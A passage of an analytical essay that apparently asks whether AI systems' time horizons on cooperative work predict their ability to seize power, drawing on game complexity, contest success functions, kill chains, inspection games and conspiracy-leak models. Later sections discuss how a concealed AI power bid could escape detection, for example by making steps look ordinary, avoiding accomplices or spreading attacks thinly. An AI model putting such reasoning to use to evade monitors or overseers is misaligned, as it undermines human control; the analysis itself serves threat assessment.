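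Pure conflict can be easier to compute than a partly friendly relationship. In a zero-sum game where two players each make a single choice, linear programming finds the max-min value and the strategies that secure it. If their interests only partly conflict, a Nash equilibrium still always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast way to solve any PPAD-complete problem. Teammates also add difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams with at least two members each are in pure conflict. These results show that opposed interests are not what makes such a game hard to solve, but they do not show that friends are harder to deal with than enemies, because an equilibrium is not necessarily a good plan for either side.

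### Teams that cannot share what they know

The table also shows that missing information can make planning hard even without an opponent. A single planner who cannot see the whole situation, such as a doctor treating an unidentified illness, faces a PSPACE-complete problem over a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, some versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

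Bernstein and colleagues added a second planner on the same side. Their examples included robots that play football together and a power grid with several controllers. The teammates want the same result, but each must act only on its own partial view of the situation. Deciding whether such a team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even with two members, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved the same for a bounded game against an opponent.

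The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which every square of an enormous board needs a tile that fits its neighbours. Two teammates each learn the position of one square, chosen at random, and name a tile for it without knowing which square the other has. They incur a penalty if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. A short description can specify a board with exponentially many squares, so planning for this brief cooperative task can require solving a huge puzzle.

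If the teammates could tell each other everything without penalty, they could plan as a single planner would. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting teammates communicate, with a penalty for doing so, left the worst-case complexity class unchanged for every type of team problem they studied. One reason is that the penalty may be too large for messages to be worth sending. They also identified easier cases, some of them in P, in which the teammates' actions and observations affect each other less.

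Measuring what opposition adds requires comparing a cooperative team with a team that has rivals. In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied the problem of deciding whether one team has a plan that gives each of its members a positive expected reward whatever an equally large rival team does. They proved that, for teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP with an *NP oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in a single step. Their method guesses the first team's plan, writes out the planning problem this leaves for the rivals, and uses the oracle to check whether the rivals have a reply that defeats the plan, an extra step that the opponents make necessary.

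This result is the closest in the table to a theorem in favour of the adversarial claim, but it has limits. If P turned out to equal NP, a machine could compute the oracle's answers itself, and the class would be the same as NEXP. Goldsmith and Mundhenk also left open how hard the problem is for one planner against one opponent, or against many. They allowed the rivals to do anything, including ruin themselves. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, required the first team's plan to succeed only when the rivals' expected reward is also positive. That problem belongs to the same class, and the proof covers teams of every size.

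In a bid for power, opposition may matter most because it limits what conspirators can tell each other. Conspirators who trust each other completely can plan as one if they can talk. If they stop talking because someone may be listening, each has to act only on what they have seen themselves, so they face the team problem as well as the opponent. The drug developers can avoid the team problem by holding a meeting. Defenders who cannot communicate also face it.

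### Plans of a fixed size

None of these results measures the difficulty of a particular plan. A complexity class describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows as problems get larger without limit, and a takeover of one company is a single case of one size. If the planner in the six-move example has two possible actions at each turn, there are 64 × 100,000, or 6.4 million, lines of play. A modern computer can check all of them quickly, although the general problem is PSPACE-complete. With twelve moves there are about 410 trillion. The class correctly predicts this rapid growth, but it does not show whether a real plan is more like the six-move case or the twelve-move one, or whether most of the branches matter.

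The hardest cases may also be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's average running time after small random changes to a problem's numbers. For these two-player games without chance moves, that average is polynomial. A game can therefore be very hard for the algorithm only if its payoffs have unusually precise values, which the stakes in a real conflict are unlikely to have.

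Progress on worst cases can likewise make little practical difference. For years, many computer scientists assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow predicted that no version of that algorithm would ever beat the methods engineers already use on large satisfiability problems, even though those methods lack its worst-case guarantee.

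Most of the classes in the table also concern optimal plans, or plans that reach a set level of success whatever happens, and people rarely need either. Chess programs beat every human player without working out the result of perfect play, because their opponents cannot work it out either. The company's owners would also have to search the same branching set of moves and replies for their best defence, with limited time and attention. The takeover team can therefore win with a plan full of gaps if the owners do not find the gaps in time.

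## Relative ability and the opponents that ordinary work already faces

The takeover team's chances depend on its ability relative to that of the company's owners, whereas whether a drug works depends on the developers' skill and effort and on the disease. Economists use different formulas for the two cases. A *production function* gives the output that a producer gets from labour, equipment and materials. A *contest success function* gives a side's chance of winning from its effort relative to its rivals' effort. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions* that a contest function yields a probability rather than a quantity of goods, and that a rival's effort lowers that probability. "Effort" can mean hours or money, or what these produce, such as advertisements or trained soldiers.

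### The ratio formula

The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known contest success function in 1980 to study *rent-seeking*, which means spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly or an import licence, without producing anything. If one side makes effort *x* and the other makes effort *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *xᵐ* / (*xᵐ* + *yᵐ*).

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls *m* the "mass effect parameter", which measures how much an advantage in effort affects the chance of winning. If the efforts *x* and *y* are 2 and 1, and *m* is 1, the first side wins with probability 2/3. If both sides double their efforts, the probability is 4/(4 + 2), which is still 2/3, so neither side gains from the extra work. With the original efforts and an *m* of 3, the probability rises to 8/9. As *m* approaches zero, each side's chance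 of winning approaches 1/2, and as *m* grows without limit, the side that makes more effort becomes certain to win.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the ratio formula from general assumptions about contests. The main assumption is that the odds between two contestants do not depend on anyone else's effort, which would be false if bystanders joined the weaker side.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts. If that formula also gives the first side a chance of 2/3 when the efforts are 2 and 1, doubling both efforts raises its chance to 80%, because the difference also doubles. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula suited armies on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula suited conflicts in which the losers have refuges and the winners get tired or distracted. Researchers can't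 easily tell from data which formula is right. Jia and colleagues reported that the most common formulas are practically indistinguishable when fitted to real contests, and that researchers can seldom observe effort directly. Nobody has measured *m* for a takeover battle, let alone for an attempt by an AI system to seize power.

Chess has better data. Its players use the Elo rating system, in which a player rated *r*₁ has an expected score against a player rated *r*₂ of

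1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400)).

A player with a 200-point lead therefore wins about 76% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain that this is the ratio formula on a logarithmic scale. A player with that lead has about 3.2 times the opponent's playing strength, and if both players improve by 200 points, their chances against each other stay the same. The system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, noted that ratings are useless for games like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption is false. A strategy that defeats one kind of opponent may likewise fail against another that is no stronger overall.

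### Why a contested task has no fixed length

The research organisation METR measures AI systems' time horizons in hours of skilled human work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, well specified and drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The difficulty of such tasks is roughly stable. If a program took programmers eight hours to write last year, equally good programmers with the same tools will need about eight hours this year.

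A lawsuit is different because the hours needed to win depend on how much work the other side does. Suppose that two lawyers are equally skilled, their cases are equally good and *m* is 1. A lawyer who works for 100 hours has a 50% chance of winning if the other also works for 100 hours, 33% if the other works for 200, and 9% if the other works for 1,000. For an 80% chance, she has to work four times as many hours as her opponent. Giving the opponent better software has the same effect as giving them more hours. So winning the case doesn't take a fixed number of human hours. A tester could measure how long people need to beat one particular opponent, such as an old version of a chess program, but the figure would be out of date as soon as real opponents improved.

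In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) call such measures positional because they depend on several players' abilities at once. In the paper's simple model of time horizons, a task consists of independent steps, and the system fails at each one with probability *e*. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/*e* steps, or 693 steps at an error rate of 0.1% per step. In cooperative work, the error rate depends on the system and the task, but an opponent who looks for weak points can raise it. If opposition doubles the rate to 0.2%, the system's horizon falls to about 346 steps.

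To complete 693 contested steps half the time, the system would then need to be good enough to complete 1,386 cooperative ones half the time. Opposition here doubles the difficulty, whatever the length of the project. The stronger reading of "harder" requires this factor to grow with length. That happens only if something else also grows with length, for instance if the opponent keeps learning during the project and the error rate keeps rising.

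This complicates comparing contested and cooperative projects "of the same length". Two projects can both take three calendar years, but the ability the contested one requires depends on who the opponents are and when the project takes place. If the opponents are people without AI, their strength hardly changes, and improving AI systems may overtake them quickly, as chess programs overtook human players. If the opponents use AI that improves as fast as the attacker's, as Barak and Edelman expected people to do, the attacker may get no closer to winning, however long its time horizon on other work becomes.

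The comparison is also uncertain on the cooperative side. METR (2026) warned against reading much into a time horizon of months or years, partly because all its tasks were self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months require collaboration. A system with a measured horizon of three years might therefore be unable to run a three-year drug project, even if everyone involved tried to help.

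### How large a lead an AI system could gain

A sceptic can reply that relative ability only moves the question. A contested task may have no fixed length, but an AI system would still win if its lead were large enough, and it might get one by working faster than people, running many copies of itself and costing less. The ratio formula shows how much such a lead would be worth:

| Effort compared with the opponent's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
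|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 51% | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a large *m*, even a small lead decides most contests. A small *m* gives the weaker side a better chance, whether it is defending or attacking. If *m* is 0.5, an attacker with a tenth of the defenders' effort still wins 24% of the time, compared with 0.1% if *m* is 3. If chance plays a large part in business and politics, as Barak and Edelman believe, a superior AI is less likely to win, but early attempts by inferior ones are more dangerous.

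Board games give a few measurements of how computing power affects the chance of winning. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that a program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of games, which matches the ratio formula with an *m* of 1. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power and the highest number wins. Neumann and Gros calculated from his data that *m* was closer to 1.3, and measured 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. To win 99% of games, a program would need about 34 times its opponent's computation if *m* is 1.3, and more than 4,000 times if it is 0.55.

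Jones also found that more thinking during the game could make up for less training, which is some evidence that quantity can replace skill. But in Connect Four and Pentago, the gains from extra computation stopped as the programs got close to perfect play. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord that found sharply diminishing returns when AI systems spend more computation on each of METR's tasks. Adding copies also has limits, since a thousand copies of a legal AI could read every document in a case overnight but could still give the judge only one closing argument.

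The kind of lead that matters depends on the contest. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that a less intelligent but faster model may win a race, and that a cheap one may win where the volume of attacks and defences decides the outcome. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between an intruder getting past several defences and the defenders detecting it, and finds that a small change in their relative speed can have the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. For example, if an intruder must get past ten defences and has a 50% chance of beating each one before it responds, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If greater speed raises that chance to 60%, about one attempt in 165 succeeds.

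The sides in a power struggle also seldom start out equal. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio formula that gives one side's effort more weight, and Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derived versions in which a contestant starts ahead. People who already control the money, the police and the data centres have both kinds of advantage. If each unit of their effort counts three times as much as the attacker's and *m* is 1, an attacker who puts in twice as much effort as they do wins only 40% of the time.

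But an attacker can also spend effort on making the defence less effective. Bono (2026) models this for computer security in *The Adversarial Discount*. If a company's AI is good at detecting intruders, attackers work on evading detection, and if it is good at sorting alarms, they flood it with alarms. To put invented numbers into Bono's formula, suppose intruders would succeed 20% of the time with no AI on either side, and the defender's AI cuts this to 6%. If the attackers' AI doubles their strength, they succeed 11% of the time. If it also halves the added protection from the defender's AI, they succeed 17% of the time, and the defender has lost most of the benefit of its AI.

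Whether one side's advantage in such a race keeps growing depends on the model. Under Bono's assumptions, both sides' investments settle at a single stable level wherever they start. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), each side's ability instead accumulates over time, and the attacker's advantage in causing rare, system-wide damage compounds. The adversarial claim holds only if defenders keep up, and neither model shows that they will.

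### Opponents in ordinary work

The argument from opposition also assumes that most useful work does not involve opponents. Many people are paid to deal with them:

| Work | Opponents | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | The other side's lawyers | Court procedure and a judge |
| Sales | Rival sellers and, over the price, the customer | Consumer and competition law |
| Trading | Other traders | Exchange rules and the money they can stake |
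| Negotiation | The other party | Its own interest in reaching a deal |
| Security | Intruders | The law, which they are already breaking |
| Electoral politics | Rival candidates | Election law and the prospect of another election |
| War | Enemy forces | The laws of war, if they obey them |

Even research can be a contest. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms choose how many experiments to run, and the firm with the best design gets the patent. Each firm's chance of winning follows the ratio formula with an *m* of 1. A drug developer with competitors is in such a contest. A rival's work reduces the developer's chance of a patent, but it does not make the developer's molecule less likely to work, and patients get a drug whichever firm wins. An AI system that helped to design the molecule would need to be good at chemistry, but could ignore the rival firm.

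Jobs with opponents also contain a lot of cooperative work. Lawyers draft wills and contracts that all parties want, and an army spends much of its time on maintenance, transport and training. Counting contested occupations would therefore overstate how much work consists of outwitting somebody, though leaving out researchers and managers would miss some of it.

Economists have tried to measure conflict and protection in two main ways. Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev counted what they call *guard labor*. In a 2014 *New York Times* article, they put it at 5.2 million American workers in 2011, or between 3% and 4% of the labour force. The count covered private guards, police, soldiers, prison and court officials, civilian employees of the military and people who make weapons. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, the share had risen fivefold since 1890 and was the highest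 of any advanced industrial country. Their earlier, much broader measure also included workplace supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that the threat of losing a job disciplines those who have one.

Neither count measures the share of work that faces an adaptive opponent. The narrow count leaves out trial lawyers, traders, sales staff and political campaigners, but includes guards who may go years without meeting an intruder. The broad count includes people who are not working.

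Estimates of rent-seeking count the value of the prizes. Anne Krueger, who gave the field its name in 1974, estimated that the privileges people competed for were worth about 7% of national income in India, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% in Turkey. These figures equal the resources spent on the contest only if the competitors together spend as much as the prize is worth. Tullock's formula implies that they often spend less. If two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V* and *m* is 1, each does best to spend *V*/4, so together they spend half its value. With ten rivals the total is 90%. Some of that spending may also be useful, as it is when the prize is a patent.

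These figures are consistent with the premise that most work is not mainly a fight, but they do not establish it. They also do not measure how much contested work matters to an AI system's record. Even if only a twentieth of paid work involved serious opponents, AI systems that did that work would build up a long record of wins and losses against people trying to beat them. It would be too strong to conclude that useful work by these systems gives no evidence about their ability to take power.

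### Rivalry under rules

In most of these jobs, rules limit what opponents can do. A lawyer may attack the other side's evidence, but may not cut off the electricity to its office, empty its bank account or have its staff arrested. A court or regulator enforces the limits, and the loser can usually return with another case. But people who discover an AI system trying to take power over them can attack the system itself by switching it off, deleting its copies, or blocking its accounts and network access.

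In the ratio formula, an ordinary rival raises *y*, while an opponent who can shut the planner down may also reduce *x* to zero. Hirshleifer pointed out that under this formula, a side that makes no effort loses everything if the other side makes any. A trading firm can lose money on most days and still survive and adjust its methods, but a system that its opponents can shut down may get no second attempt.

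A small advantage helps more when a contest allows some losses than when a single loss ends it. Suppose a system has a 55% chance of winning each round, independent of the others. If it needs to win most of 101 rounds, it succeeds about 84% of the time, so a long series magnifies its advantage. If it needs to win ten rounds in a row, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Commercial contests often allow losses, since a firm that wins 55% of its sales pitches will do well. A concealed bid for power may not, unless the planner can retreat and try again.

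Rules restrict people who are defending their power too. The owners of a company cannot legally seize the bidder's computers, and a government may need a court order to shut down a business that has broken no law. People also do not always resist as hard as they can. In Hirshleifer's example of his difference formula, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it less does best to make no effort, and still keeps about 7% of the prize. People whose lives or freedom were at stake would have more reason to resist, but a gradual loss of influence might not seem worth resisting.

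Skill at ordinary rivalry is therefore relevant to gaining power, but not enough. A system that negotiates well has learned something about what people conceal and when they will give way, but it may not have learned anything about operating while the other side tries to remove it from the computers it runs on.

### Commercial demand for adversarial skill

Companies may train AI systems in these skills simply because customers will pay for them. Demand for the strongest system is also unusually high in contested work. A firm gains little from replacing a program that already does its accounts well enough, but in a lawsuit or a market, a program that was good enough last year may lose once the other side buys a better one. Fogelson and colleagues note that in winner-takes-all competition, the reward can keep going to the leading model even as its lead shrinks to almost nothing. Traders, litigators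 and armies may therefore pay for improvements that most other customers would not notice.

The demand is already visible in computer security. Bono wrote in May 2026 that open models, AI services and ready-made attack tools had made offensive AI available to every type of attacker. In his account, AI was at first so expensive that attackers gained from using it only against companies with AI defences worth undermining. Now that it costs almost nothing to adopt, attackers use it whatever the defenders do, and companies have to decide how, rather than whether, to invest in AI defences. Researchers test attack and defence together, as in the contests between AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Some of the strongest systems may never be sold publicly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that governments could keep a lead in offensive cyber operations by using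 classified data and tools, even if they don't lead in AI generally.

Skill at breaking into computers does not show that a system can outmanoeuvre a board of directors, which may be harder to train. Jones's programs learned Hex entirely by playing against themselves, which works because a computer can reproduce the game exactly and score it immediately. No such simulation exists for a hostile takeover, and a real takeover may take years to produce a single result. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that AI systems that rapidly improve themselves through AI research would have to learn almost everything about humans from existing records, with hardly any live interaction. In principle, they could therefore improve a great deal without becoming better strategists than people.

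Commercial use would provide some of the missing practice. An AI system that conducts thousands of price negotiations a day faces real people who bluff and change their tactics, and each negotiation soon ends with or without a deal. Developers could train later versions on these results. Such training would favour short contests with clear outcomes over long political struggles, so adversarial skill might develop first in contests that last minutes or days.

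The same market also equips defenders, though perhaps not in the way they most need. In Bono's model, if a warning from one system does not help a company detect attacks on its others, the company's defences are spread thinner as the number of systems grows, until they barely matter. If warnings carry over fully, the number of systems makes no difference. Bono extended this informally to many companies, arguing that they will spend too much on private defences, which partly send attackers to somebody else, and too little on shared warnings, which benefit everyone. An AI system that attacked many organisations a little at a time would benefit from that pattern of spending, because each victim would see only a small part of the attack.

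## How the chance of discovery grows with the length of a plan

A victim who sees only a small part of an attack may still start asking questions. In the company takeover, a clerk might notice that several unfamiliar funds have been buying shares, and the board might hire an investigator, who finds one bidder behind all of them. For a plan to be discovered, an action must leave a trace, somebody must notice it, an inquiry must begin, and the inquiry must uncover the plan. As an invented example, suppose that a step leaves a visible trace half the time, somebody notices one trace in five, two in five noticed traces lead to an inquiry, and half of the inquiries uncover the plan. The chance that a single step exposes the plan is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%.

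The *detection hazard* is the chance, per step or per unit of time, that someone discovers a concealed plan. If the hazard *h* is the same for every step and the steps are independent, a plan of *n* steps stays hidden with probability (1 − *h*)*ⁿ*:

| Steps | *h* = 1% | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Doubling the length of a plan squares its chance of staying hidden, because the second half carries the same risk of discovery as the first. At a hazard of 2%, for example, a plan with a 0.55 chance of staying hidden would have a chance of 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.30, if it were twice as long. Halving the hazard allows a plan to be about twice as long with the same overall risk of discovery.

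### Failure without an opponent

Long projects can fail even when nobody is looking for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent fails at ordinary tasks at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its 50% time horizon, the length of task it finishes half the time, is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom.

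Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks. His model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in the data, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the prediction given the noise. Ord's curve fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter, but he did not formally compare the two statistically. He also noted that a computer could score every task and that his model might not apply to other kinds of work.

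In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis in which agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. The analysis uses a curve with a shape parameter *k*, where doubling a task's length raises the success rate to the power 2*ᵏ*. A constant failure rate corresponds to a *k* of 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so doubling the length of a task with a 50% success rate would lower that rate to about 35% for agents and 41% for people.

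The apparent decline in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If every task has a constant failure rate but some rates are higher, agents fail at most of the hard tasks early, and the average rate among the remaining tasks goes down. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot rule it out, and looked instead at how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. If each task's failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of one length equals the chance of succeeding once at double that length, because doubling the length squares the probability of success.

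Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly declined. In METR's older data, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate when Zhao compared runs from different batches. The newer data showed the same signs for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. These conclusions assume that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which cannot be tested with these data, so the exact shape of the decay is still unknown. But success falls with length even in cooperative work, and the risk of discovery adds a second failure rate.

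### A limit on the length of secret plans

A second rate matters most if improvements in the planner's ability do not reduce it. Suppose that a system fails at each step with probability *e*, as in Fogelson and colleagues' model, and that investigators expose it with probability *h*. It completes *n* secret steps with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*(1 − *h*)*ⁿ*. If *h* stays at 2% however able the system becomes, completing a secret plan half the time requires the following ability at cooperative work:

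| Secret steps | Cooperative steps the system must be able to complete half the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 239 | 8.0 |
| 35 | No number is enough | – |

Even a system that never made an error would complete the 35-step plan less than half the time, because investigators would usually expose it first. Under these assumptions, opposition multiplies the difficulty by a factor that grows with the plan's length, as the stronger reading of "harder" requires.

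The result depends on the hazard *h* staying fixed. A more able system might also leave fewer traces, which would lower *h*. If *h* always fell in proportion to *e*, the factor would be the same for plans of every length. Investigators with better tools could raise *h* again. A record of success at cooperative tasks can be used to estimate *e* but not *h*.

### One opening or one detection

A common saying in computer security is that defenders have to guard every entrance while an attacker needs only one. If a company has a hundred entrances and each has a 99% chance of being secure, the chance that at least one is open is 63%. An opposing saying is that attackers have to complete every stage of an attack unseen while defenders need to catch them only once.

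Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, argued for the defenders' advantage. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which faced groups that spent years trying to steal its secrets. They divided an intrusion into a *kill chain* of seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruders choose and study a target.
2. Weaponization: they build a file that carries hostile code.
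3. Delivery: they send it, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs on the victim's computer.
5. Installation: it sets up a lasting way in.
6. Command and control: the computer contacts the intruders, who can now direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: they take the data they came for, or move on to other computers.

Defenders can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of its seven stages. If intruders have an 80% chance of getting through each stage, they complete all seven 21% of the time.

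These two sayings describe different parts of an attack. The attackers' advantage is greatest when getting in is nearly the whole job, as it is for a thief who needs only a minute inside. It is also large when failed attempts have no consequences, since ten independent attempts, each with a 21% chance of success, give a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. The defenders have the advantage when the attackers still have a lot to do after getting in, and somebody is watching those later stages and can respond in time. Most plans to gain lasting power are more like a long intrusion than a quick theft.

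Hutchins and colleagues also denied that repeated attempts are independent. In their example, a group tried three times in seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In March, the group reused the exploit with a new delivery method, which got past the earlier defences, but the defenders had a countermeasure at another stage. By June, they had countermeasures at several stages. The group could have avoided this by changing everything each time, but intruders reuse tools because new ones are expensive. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", provided that defenders adapt faster. However, their evidence came from intrusions that the company had found, and it could not have learned from those it missed.

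### Regular inspection

Defenders can also act without waiting for an alarm, for example by changing passwords every month. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game of "stealthy takeover" in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a computer. Each has a button that takes control of the resource, and neither can see the other's presses. A light flashes if a press takes the resource from the other player, so a player finds out who held it only by pressing. Each player's score is their time in control minus a penalty for each press.

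Suppose the defender presses every 10 days and the attacker every 20, starting at random times. The attacker presses in half of the defender's 10-day intervals, and each press gives the attacker control for half the interval on average. The attacker therefore holds the resource 25% of the time. If the defender presses every 5 days instead, the attacker's share falls to 12.5%.

Frequent inspection can also make an attack pointless. When the defender presses every 10 days, an attack gains at most 5 days of control on average. If an attack costs more than those 5 days are worth, the attacker does best to give up, even if the defender has never caught anyone. The defender also pays for each press, so the strategy makes sense only if inspecting is much cheaper than attacking. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommended designing systems that are cheap to reset, such as virtual machines, which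 a company can replace with a clean copy.

A fixed inspection timetable works badly against an attacker who can find out when the last inspection took place. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that the defender can remove this advantage by inspecting at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. The attacker then can't use the time of the last inspection to predict the next one, so the best reply is to attack on a regular schedule. Under random inspection, the attacker faces a constant hazard of losing control.

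In *FlipIt*, however, an attacker who loses control can return whenever the expected gain justifies it, and faces no retaliation. A plan's success therefore depends on the longest stretch of uninterrupted control it needs. A plan that needs 30 unbroken days fails if the defender resets control every 10 days, whereas one that can continue where it left off is only delayed. The game also assumes that the defender's move always restores control, but people who have lost control of an institution may not be able to regain it by inspecting it.

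### Leaks from inside

Plans that involve many people face another risk, since any of them may talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated this risk in order to test popular conspiracy theories. In his model, each of *N* conspirators has a probability *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, so nobody does with probability (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. An additional person therefore affects secrecy in the same way as an additional step does in the survival formula. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

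*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
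| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and used the lowest of the three results in his calculations. For a faked moon landing, he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965. The chance of exposure then passes 95% after 3.68 years. At most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, or 125 people for a century.

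The formula wrongly treats *φ*, the probability of a leak in one year, as a rate. Because a probability cannot exceed one, even a conspiracy of the entire human race would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If each person's risk is added to the total instead, the moon hoax reaches 95% after 1.8 years. For conspiracies whose members die off, the original paper also mistakenly showed the chance of having been exposed falling over time, although an exposure cannot be undone. Statisticians who spoke to the magazine Little Atoms thought the mathematics was wrong, and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, gave a formula that allows the number of conspirators to change. His results for a constant number stayed the same.

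A more serious problem is that Grimes could use only conspiracies that somebody had exposed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out that nobody can count the secrets that people are still keeping. As an invented example, suppose that half of all conspiracies have a 20% chance of exposure each year and half have a 1% chance. After ten years, about 90% of the exposed conspiracies would come from the first group, and a researcher who studied only those would think secrets much harder to keep than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought that his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed it.

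Hagen also objected to counting everyone who works for an institution, since perhaps a few hundred people would have had to know that the moon landing was fake. With 400 conspirators and Grimes's *p*, the chance of exposure is 8% after fifty years. But the same correction applies to the cases Grimes used to estimate *p*. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about the surveillance, *p* is a hundred times as high, and 400 moon conspirators reach a 95% chance of exposure in about twenty years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people knew the secret in each case, and Grimes had no good data on this.

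Price-fixing cartels are a better comparison, because economists have tried to estimate how many stay hidden. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that cartels last five to eight years on average, and most of its estimates of the share that authorities uncover fall between 10% and 33%. If cartels face constant yearly chances of discovery and of collapse, these figures imply a chance of discovery of roughly 1% to 7% a year. Many of the figures are old, and lifetimes usually come from discovered cartels. Harrington and Wei warned in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that these may not be typical, and they used a model of how cartels form, collapse and get discovered to bound the error.

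Exposure may also come too late to matter. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, noted that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. For a bid for power, the *n* in the survival formula should therefore count only the steps taken while opponents can still reverse the result. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, added that arguments from leaks cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need to recruit anyone. Grimes's leak rate would hardly apply to an AI system that acted without human accomplices. The risk of discovery would then come from outside investigators, whom Grimes left out of his model and whose work, Ross observed, can take a long time.

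### When the hazard is not constant

The survival formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, but many steps in a secret plan look like ordinary work. A hostile bidder's purchase of shares may look just like a pension fund's. If only 10 of a plan's 60 steps could arouse suspicion, and each of those carries a 5% risk of discovery, the plan has a 0.60 chance of staying hidden, compared with 0.30 if all 60 steps carry a 2% risk. Counting steps can therefore make a long plan seem riskier than it is. Some steps, such as replacing the board of directors, are conspicuous whatever came before them.

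Discoveries may also be correlated, because the same people are watching throughout. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody is watching, and otherwise the hazard is 4% per step. The average hazard at the start is still 2%, but a 60-step plan now stays hidden with probability 0.54. As in METR's mixture of easy and hard tasks, most plans that survive the early steps were never in much danger. If defenders go a long time without discovering a plot, it may be because nobody is plotting or because their monitoring does not work.

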